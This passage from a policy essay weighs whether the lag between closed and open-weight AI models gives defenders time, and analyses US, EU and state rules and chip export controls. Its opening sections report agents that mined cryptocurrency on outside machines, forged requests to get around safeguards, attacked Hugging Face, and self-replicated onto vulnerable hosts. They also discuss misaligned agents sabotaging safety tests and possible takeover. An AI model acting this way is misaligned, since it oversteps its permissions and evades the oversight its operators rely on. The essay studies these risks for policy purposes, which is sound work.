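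Two other cases in the review are more informative because nobody staged them. ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, connected to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek said in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards. Both cases happened on systems the developers themselves used, as OpenAI's incident did. So a model whose weights will be published may misbehave before anyone outside the developer can download them.

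Separate evidence shows that open models can copy themselves onto vulnerable machines. Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack* tested whether an agent could break into such a machine and start a working copy of itself there. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of Qwen's weights in 81%. A successful copy can then attack another machine in the same way. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts saw this more as a sign of where AI hacking tools are heading than as AI breaking loose. That seems right, because the test measured ability on vulnerable machines and not a tendency to spread.

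No open model is known to have caused serious harm on its own initiative outside a test. But people who run open weights privately don't have to tell anyone what happens. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Reuters that incidents in China might not become public. The evidence that such events start at AI developers may therefore partly reflect where people look.

### Why the lag does less against loss of control

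Closed developers use new models internally before selling them, sometimes for AI research itself. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that misaligned agents doing this research could sabotage safety tests or use the company's computers for their own projects. When the paper came out, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those in internal use. A government with six months' warning of an open release could therefore still have no warning of a disaster inside a laboratory.

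The other reason is that defences may not work. Toner, whose adaptation buffer is a response to misuse, feels "much less sanguine" about adaptation as a response to AI takeover. Societies have long experience of bad people getting more powerful tools, but none of machines more capable than humans. For example, a hospital can fix the flaw that attackers are using, but a system better at hacking than everyone who protects the hospital may find another.

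Adaptation still helps against the systems of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that people had left in public and flaws that companies can fix. Removing these would have hindered the agents, as it hinders criminals.

Toner also suspects that some people who campaign against open models on misuse grounds are at least as worried about takeover, which they think sounds less respectable. When she presses them, they often want only a delay of a year or two. That might be reasonable, but the delay's value depends on what developers learn in that time.

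### What developers can do before copies spread

Shutting down a misbehaving model can take a while even when its weights are closed. By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped all reported workloads on the family of research models and locked down the weights. It stopped training and inference for the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had overlooked. Even with full control of its computers, the company needed more than a week to find every version, and it couldn't have done so at all if the weights had been open.

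A developer can also find out why a model misbehaved. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The agents kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for saying a task is impossible and stopping safely. An open developer can do the same, because OpenAI published its findings.

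The current lag may be long enough to understand a failure but too short to develop a new safety method and get other developers to use it. METR thinks a full investigation into the root causes of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which would fit into a lag of four to seven months. But Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need over two years of preparation.

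Some fixes also don't carry over to open models. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. People who run open weights can leave those protections out, so changes to training are more useful for open models, though fine-tuning may undo them.

A delay also hinders safety research. The METR and Redwood investigators could study the incident only because OpenAI gave them access, whereas any researcher with enough hardware can examine an open model. This matters if warnings are rare, and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack "might be the last one we get".

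### Two imaginary models

This example uses invented numbers to compare two hypothetical models. One is dangerous only when malicious people use it, and the other secretly pursues its own aims no matter who runs it.

The first model attacks only when a person tells it to. If anyone can download it, attackers use it for two successful attacks a month. While it is closed, safeguards stop 95% of these attacks. Twelve months after the closed release, defenders finish a protection that stops 90% of the remaining attacks, whether the model is open or closed.

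The second model ignores its users' intentions. Each month there is a 1% chance that the closed developer's copies cause a disaster, and the total rises to 5% once there are open copies too. After twelve months the developer finds a training method that solves the problem. This makes its own copies and any open model released later safe, but the open copies already in circulation still carry a 4% risk each month.

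| Lag | First model: attacks within three years | Second model: chance of disaster within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 80% |
| Six months | 17 | 74% |
| Three years | 1 | 11% |

In the misuse model, a six-month lag prevents about 40% of attacks, even though the protection isn't ready when the open version arrives. The same lag does little in the loss-of-control model, because the open copies still come out before the fix and nobody can recall them. There, the chance of disaster is still 67% with a lag of just under twelve months, but falls to 11% with a lag of just over twelve months, because the open model then includes the fix.

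The remaining 11% comes entirely from the closed developer, so no lag can reduce it. If the second model were capable enough to cause a disaster on its first day inside the company, all three lags would give the same result.

The comparison also depends on how quickly the developer finds the fix. If it took four months, a six-month lag would reduce the chance of disaster to 4%, and a three-year lag would do no better. If nobody found a fix, the chance of disaster during a three-year lag would be 30%, and the open release would then add to the danger. The open release would also add to the danger if the developer found a fix but the companies publishing open models didn't use it.

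Real models can pose both misuse and loss-of-control risks. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI expects attackers to copy their methods deliberately.

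## Do rules for closed developers matter when open models follow?

A law that makes OpenAI monitor its own agents could help prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, whether or not anyone else publishes an open model. But requiring OpenAI to block criminals achieves much less once they can download a model that is just as good. Critics of AI regulation who object that open models will catch up therefore have a much stronger case against the second law than the first.

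### The objection

The argument goes like this:

1. A safety rule binds only some developers.
2. Other developers release open models of similar ability within months.
3. People who want to cause harm can then use those models instead.
4. So the rule delays harm by a few months at most.
5. Developers who follow the rule bear costs that the others avoid.
6. Therefore the rule isn't worth having.

Premise 2 requires only one developer willing to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

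The costs in premise 5 are real. Semafor reported that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that GPT-5.6 would go to a small number of vetted organisations first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Moonshot, which needed no American approval, put Kimi K3 on sale 20 days after OpenAI's confirmation.

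But the conclusion doesn't follow. A few months can be enough to fix important flaws, and these rules have purposes other than stopping malicious users. Someone who accepts the first five steps could also conclude that the rules should cover more developers.

### Who the rules cover

Premise 1 is less accurate than it sounds, because several laws cover open and foreign models, at least on paper:

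| Rule | Who has duties | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk" | Exempt from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk | Covered if they offer the model in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million | No exemption | Unclear if they train elsewhere |
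| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | No exemption | Covered if the model is available in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Probably no exemption | Unclear |
| US testing programme | American developers of closed models with top hacking ability, who volunteer | Left out, according to press reports | Left out |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from some technical documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk. An EU code of practice helps companies comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages safeguards before an open model is released and clear warnings to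 the people who build on it, because developers can't easily monitor open models after release.

New York's law is also explicit. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. The act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it should reach a Chinese model that New Yorkers download. The governor evidently had open models in mind when she signed the original act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her statement that a developer reporting an incident may explain how little it knows about a model someone else has modified.

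New York took much of this from California's SB 53, which defines deployment in the same way. But according to JD Supra, the California law applies to developers that train models in California, which would leave out most Chinese developers. Illinois largely follows both states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law therefore probably treats open models as they do, but whether it covers foreign developers is harder to predict because California and New York differ on that point.

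Even New York's law has large gaps. A model counts as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, and many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Suppose a developer trains an open model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

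This is about 7% of New York's threshold and also below the EU's. Further training would add to the total, and the EU can decide that a model below its threshold poses systemic risk. But an efficient open model could fall outside New York's law even if it matches an older closed model that the law covers.

New York also exempts developers from most duties if they and their affiliates earned $500 million or less in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish some basic facts about it, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other people's models have no duties. If a New York company hosts a Chinese open model,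 the state would have to pursue the developer in China, where it would probably struggle to collect a fine.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to its developers' open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules mostly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour.

### The American testing programme

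The objection fits the federal testing programme best. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement with developers:

- The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
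- A developer can ask whether a model it is building will qualify.
- It can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order rules out mandatory licensing and doesn't mention open weights. The exemption for open models comes from the framework that officials wrote afterwards, which the White House presented to companies on 4 August but didn't publish. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework restricts open models once their developers have released them. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies that Chinese open models would not face testing. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*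 (2026), citing American press reports, says American open models are outside the programme too, but that officials might review them later if their abilities jumped. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered among the things outsiders didn't know.

The programme may not be very voluntary for the companies it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and Xinhua reports that some people in the industry think releasing a model without the review would be risky. A closed American developer may therefore feel it has to wait for the review, while a Chinese developer of an open model doesn't.

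### What survives a four-month lag

Defenders of these rules have several replies. They don't all depend on the lag to the same extent.

One reply is that rules for closed developers apply to the newest capabilities, when people know least about them. A government that tests the first model able to attack a power grid can warn the grid's operators before an open equivalent exists. A four-month lag leaves time for a 30-day test and a warning, but the test may use up time that defenders need. Suppose a closed model is ready on 1 January and an open equivalent will appear on 1 May. If the government tests the closed model for 30 days before defenders get it, defenders have 90 days to use it instead of 120. The test is worthwhile if the testers learn something important or help defenders start on the right systems. If the open developer trains on the closed model's outputs, delaying the closed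 release may also delay the open one, and defenders may lose no time.

Four months can therefore be enough for testing and warning, but protecting organisations that take six months to install a fix requires a longer lag or much faster repairs.

Another reply is that the rules produce information that others can use. If the lag is short, that information must come out quickly to be useful. In New York, a large developer must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk by the day it deploys the model. Defenders can read the summary immediately, and outside testers can try similar tests on the open equivalent when it appears.

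Other information arrives much later. New York's incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests. The office may share them with other parts of government, but it publishes a summary only once a year, starting in January 2028, so the public might wait a year to learn about an incident from early 2027. Illinois' audits are also annual. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). With a four-month lag, an open equivalent could appear before a closed model's second test.

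The reply about risks inside the company is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the lag. New York requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state a summary of these risks every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The Hugging Face attack began with this kind of internal use. A quarterly summary could have prompted someone outside OpenAI to ask how the company was monitoring its agents, though it might not have prevented the attack.

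Finally, governments can extend the rules to open releases. Once every capable developer has to follow a rule, premise 1 is false and the rule no longer depends on a lag. But negotiating such a rule with China would take much longer than four months, so governments would have to start before a dangerous closed model appears. A rule for American developers alone would be quicker. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting the leading American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would regularly publish capable open models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This would make American open releases safer, but Chinese developers could still publish what they liked.

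### Three duties

The objection assumes that rules are meant to stop users from doing harm. Of the three duties below, only the duty to block misuse has that as its main purpose.

New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights, and decide whether a model is safe to release or use internally. Once an open model matches a company's model, the framework's safeguards for users matter less, but the company still has weights to protect and agents to control. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for its first failure to follow its framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that materially changes its framework must publish and justify the change within 30 days. This requirement would apply to a change like the one Anthropic made to its pause commitment in 2026.

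This duty is weak because the company writes the framework itself and can comply while promising very little. That weakness has little to do with open models.

New York's law also limits how far a company can use the objection as an excuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A closed developer therefore can't ignore the danger of its model's advice on making a chemical weapon just because an open model gives the same advice.

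**Blocking misuse.** Here the objection is mostly right. Suppose that 100 people a month try to misuse a closed model and its safeguards stop 80 of them. Then an open equivalent appears, and 60 of those 80 switch to it. The other 20 give up because they don't have the money or skill to run it. The safeguards now prevent 20 cases a month instead of 80, so they have lost three quarters of their value. With these invented numbers, the first year looks like this:

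| Open equivalent appears | Cases prevented in the first year |
|---|---|
| After 4 months | 480 |
| After 8 months | 720 |
| Not in the first year | 960 |

A four-month lag preserves half of the year's benefit, and a longer lag preserves more. The calculation also covers only one model. If the developer releases a better closed model in month five, the duty to block misuse applies to the new model's capabilities, which no open model has yet. The duty becomes less valuable for each old capability, but developers keep adding new ones.

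New York mostly imposes this duty indirectly. JD Supra reports that the original RAISE Act prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The rewritten act instead requires large developers to describe how they reduce catastrophic risks and to follow that description. The objection is therefore strongest against the original prohibition, which New York has dropped. It is stronger against the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks than against New York's current law, though the EU duty also applies to open models.

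Incident reporting rules still matter after an open equivalent appears, because a closed developer can still lose control of its model and other developers can learn from the failure. The reports will cover misuse less completely but still cover events inside the company as fully as before.

New York's definition of an incident is a bigger limitation. Developers have 72 hours to report one, but misuse counts only if it leads to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. On the known facts, GTG-1002's spying wouldn't have qualified. The Hugging Face attack might not have either. It injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.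 Anthropic and OpenAI published what they knew anyway, but another company might have been free to say nothing. For incident reporting to give early warning of misuse, the law would have to cover serious cases that fall well short of a catastrophe.

### Whether to exempt open models

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Critics had accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. He denied this and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to stop misuse, because those businesses are unlikely to carry out attacks. He would require tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release, and exempt less capable models,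 such as those from startups and universities.

Amodei says governments should use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, rather than deciding in advance. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence takes years. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

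Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had taken a different view a few days earlier in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that a developer can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they warn that "premature restrictions" would reduce competition or drive innovation abroad, and argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Google and OpenAI signed the letter later, but Anthropic didn't, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, partly because they lower costs, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

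The letter and Amodei's statement are closer than the quarrel suggests, since the letter also favours "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". They disagree mainly about whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing a model.

David Sacks has a more hostile explanation. According to Fortune (2026), he accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Anthropic would benefit if its open competitors had to pass expensive tests. But Amodei's exemption for less capable models weakens the charge, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. Whether the charge is fair depends on where the government sets the threshold and how much the tests cost.

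Officials disagree too. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it came through the process. If he is right, that is a reason to avoid mandatory rules for any model, but it doesn't explain why a voluntary programme should leave out open ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones. Axios noted that when he said this in July, there were no detailed safety standards for American models.

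On safety grounds alone, the exemption seems backwards, because testing before release matters more for open models, which nobody can withdraw, than for closed ones. But a voluntary American programme was never likely to attract Chinese developers. A source told Axios that companies join to stay in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". American and British testers can also download a Chinese open model and test it without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they learn what it can do too late to influence its release.

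The exemption probably reduces safety only slightly as long as American open models are well behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo trailed by nearly six months, so testers had already had that long to study closed models of similar general ability. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, testers would have no earlier closed model of similar ability to learn from, and the programme would give the government no agreed opportunity to test the model first. The review that Xinhua describes, for open models whose abilities jump, would help only if it took place before release.

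## Open weights in United States export controls

American export law exempted open models before the testing programme did. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) allow the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. BIS has used the EAR to restrict advanced AI chips since 2022, and it used them to restrict two closed models in June 2026. The regulations generally don't apply to weights that anyone can download.

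### Why openly released weights are exempt

The regulations exclude technology that is already public. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, technology counts as "published" once the public can get it and freely pass it on, so open-weight models qualify automatically.

A licence requirement is hard to apply to a public download because it makes a supplier ask permission to serve a particular customer. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbade Hugging Face to serve users in China, someone in France could download the weights and post a copy for them elsewhere. BIS could still try to stop American developers from publishing weights, but in January 2025 it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

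BIS cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency. NTIA thought closed models were good indicators of what open models might later be able to do. It wanted independent or government audits of some closed models, especially those ahead of the best open ones, so that the lag could serve as a warning period.

### The AI Diffusion rule

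BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion rule, added a control on the weights of closed models. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The control had the classification number 4E091. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains its main parts:

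- It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold that New York later used.
- Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a licence. BIS would normally grant one for 18 allied countries and refuse one for the rest of the world.
- Companies based in the United States or an allied country could do without the licence if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China and other countries under an American arms embargo.
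- The control also covered closed weights trained abroad on chips subject to American rules. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would all hear of this claim or submit to it.
- It didn't cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open one.

BIS wanted to control weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Its second reason for the regulation was essentially the window argument. It hoped to gain time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights spread around the world.

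The rule was meant to stop other countries from getting copies of a closed model's weights. It put no new limits on using such a model through a service, and left developers to prevent misuse with their own safeguards.

The controls excluded published weights. An American company that could not supply a controlled model's weights to a firm in Beijing could therefore publish them for the whole world, including that firm.

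### How the control would have lapsed

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* confirms that a closed model weaker than the most advanced open one was exempt from the control, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each new open model could therefore remove some closed models from the control.

Here is an example with invented numbers. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes, so suppose that performance depends only on compute:

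| Date | New closed model | Best open model | Closed model under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | A: 2 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 | A |
| July, year 1 | B: 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | B |
| January, year 2 | C: 8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | C |

In July the best open model overtakes A, so anyone may export A's weights without a licence. The same happens to B in January. Each closed model is controlled for six months, which is the open-weight lag in this example. If somebody published an open model trained with 10 × 10^26 operations, C's weights would also become exempt from the licence requirement that day, and the control would cover nothing until a more powerful closed model appeared.

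In Toner's terms, the rule had a frontier target. That was sensible, because requiring a licence to export a model's weights protects nobody once an equally good model is free to download. But it also meant the rule couldn't keep any particular capability out of the wrong hands for longer than the open-weight lag.

Training compute and performance can rank models differently. Suppose an efficient open model matches A on every test but took only 0.5 × 10^26 operations to train. If BIS compared compute, A would stay controlled even though anyone could download a model that performed just as well, whereas comparing test results would release A from control. BIS would also have to decide which tests count. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but that alone wouldn't make it the more powerful model.

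### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS never had to settle these questions, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

The formal notice took a year and a half. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out in July 2026 that the control on weights was still in the regulations and that BIS could start enforcing it without any new procedure. Two months earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

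BIS repealed the Diffusion rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips and rented computing power. The repeal apparently leaves no export control written specifically for model weights.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department can also restrict exports by writing to a single company. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Lawfare, the stated reason was a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips that train it.

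The order lasted 19 days for Fable 5 and much longer for Mythos 5:

- 12 June: Anthropic disables both models worldwide.
- 26 June: a second letter exempts "certain trusted partners".
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns with additional safeguards. In mid-July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

The National Law Review says the first letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and the EAR's controls on military and intelligence users. Nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

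It's debatable whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity isn't subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. Commerce could argue that a model's answers, such as a working exploit, are themselves technology, but it gave no public reasoning.

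Much of the criticism was about this secrecy. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to raise concerns about the decision, The National reports. John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE complained that nobody knew which factors officials were using. Dean Ball, who had helped write President Trump's AI plan, said federal policy had gone from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque" within weeks. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

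Foreign governments worried instead about losing access to American AI. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would hurt both the economies that depend on the technology and the companies that sell it.

### What the order achieved

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Lawfare calls the release the market's reply, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before then. The timing still raises the question of whether the order kept anything from attackers that they couldn't download.

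Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at building exploits, so an attacker who lost access to Mythos 5 in June probably couldn't get an equivalent from Z.ai.

An order based on nationality may not have been a good way to keep attackers from using the model. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and a foreign criminal can lie about where they live or use a stolen account. The order stopped these people only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut everyone out, including defenders.

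The most useful result may have been the additional safeguards on Fable 5. If the jailbreak was serious, it was reasonable to take the model down until Anthropic had dealt with the problem, and this was possible only because the weights were closed. But a takedown doesn't require export law. Anthropic could have done it voluntarily, or a domestic safety law with published criteria and a right of appeal could have required it.

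For ordinary work, customers had good alternatives that American officials could not switch off. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release in July, Kimi K3 displaced Fable 5 at the top of a web programming leaderboard. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. The order alone can't explain that share, since Chinese open models had been gaining users for 18 months. But if the order drove more customers to Chinese developers, the extra revenue could help them train better models and shorten the lag.

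### Chip controls as an indirect route

Export controls can affect open models before anyone publishes them, by making it harder for foreign developers to get the computing power for training. A developer with fewer advanced chips has to train a smaller model or spend longer on training, and can run fewer experiments beforehand. If the developer then publishes the weights, the open model comes out later or is weaker than it would have been.

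American policy on these chips has changed repeatedly. BIS restricted exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20, but sales resumed that July. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

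Chinese companies also had ways around the controls. BIS said in the Diffusion rule that some had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Others rented chips in foreign data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. This appeared to be legal, but BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited it.

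The November 2026 rule is meant to end this practice. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November. The main changes are:

- Exporters need a licence for chips that they know are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies based in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
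- Separate data centres count as one if they share computing resources or work.
- A data centre that already provides this much power to such companies has 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the shipments.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Diffusion rule had let exporters send a company in most countries, but not China, more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

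A rough calculation shows what such a limit could do. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations, as in the earlier example of an efficient open model, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. With 750 chips, training takes

7.2 × 10^24 / (750 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 278 days

With 3,000 chips, training takes about 69 days. If the developer can get only the smaller cluster, the release comes about seven months later, which would more than double a lag of four to seven months. But a training method that needs half as many operations would cut the 278 days to 139. Developers can also use chips made in China, or rent less than the limit from several unconnected data centres. Renting this way is probably more useful for experiments than for one large training run.

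### Whether chip controls have lengthened the lag

Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are the best reason to think the controls matter. The companies rent computing power in Malaysia, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get equally good chips at home. Any delay or extra expense from these workarounds probably held back their models somewhat.

The measured lag provides little evidence that chip controls have a large effect. The lag on AISI's hacking tests narrowed between 2025 and 2026, although the controls were in force throughout. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was only about three months behind in general ability when it was released.

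But nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls. They might have kept a four-month lag from shrinking to two. The controls also had large gaps until November 2026, so their record is weak evidence of what tighter controls would do. If a Chinese developer trained a strong model on smuggled or rented American chips, it would show that enforcement had failed, and it might also suggest that the chips were important.

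The lag depends on chips, but also on how much a company spends on training, how good its researchers are, and whether it publishes its best model. Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind, even though American export controls don't stop Amazon from buying advanced chips.

Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers around the world build on each other's open models. This sceptical view fits the evidence fairly well. Buying time is enough for the window argument, which depends less on the American lead than on whether defenders get a few more months. The evidence is too weak to say much about whether the controls give them that time.

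The November rule may eventually provide better evidence. If the lag grows during 2027, tighter controls would be one possible explanation. Any effect would take time to appear, because models released early in the year may have been trained on computing power rented before November. Sales of H200 chips and improvements in Chinese chips would also make the result harder to interpret.

### Where export controls can work

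Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The experience since 2025 gives some idea of how well each possible chokepoint works:

| Where the control acts | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sent abroad | Slower training of foreign models | Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and more efficient training |
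| Rented computing power | The same, for developers who can't buy the chips | Hard to trace the real customer, and BIS's authority is uncertain |
| Closed weights sent abroad | Fewer opportunities for theft | Useful only until an equally good open model appears |
| Use of a closed model | Immediate loss of access for attackers | Defenders lose access too |
| Published weights | Very little | Anyone can copy and share them |

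Only the controls on chips and rented computing can delay an open release by a foreign developer. They do not prevent an American developer from publishing a frontier model. BIS could change its policy to require a licence for such a release, but it would have to overcome the exemption for published technology and possibly the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

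The legal basis for controlling rented computing is also uncertain. BIS asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the agency power over remote access to chips. Congress didn't pass the bill, but BIS still issued the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and could still change the rule.

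China could affect the lag more directly, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. In July President Xi urged an AI conference to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". But by October China had proposed export controls of its own, which worried foreign companies that depend on its open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but wants to make clear that it can. If it ever stopped its developers from publishing their best models, the lag would depend on the developer with the next-best open models, which in late 2026 might have been Amazon.

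## Proposals to lengthen the delay

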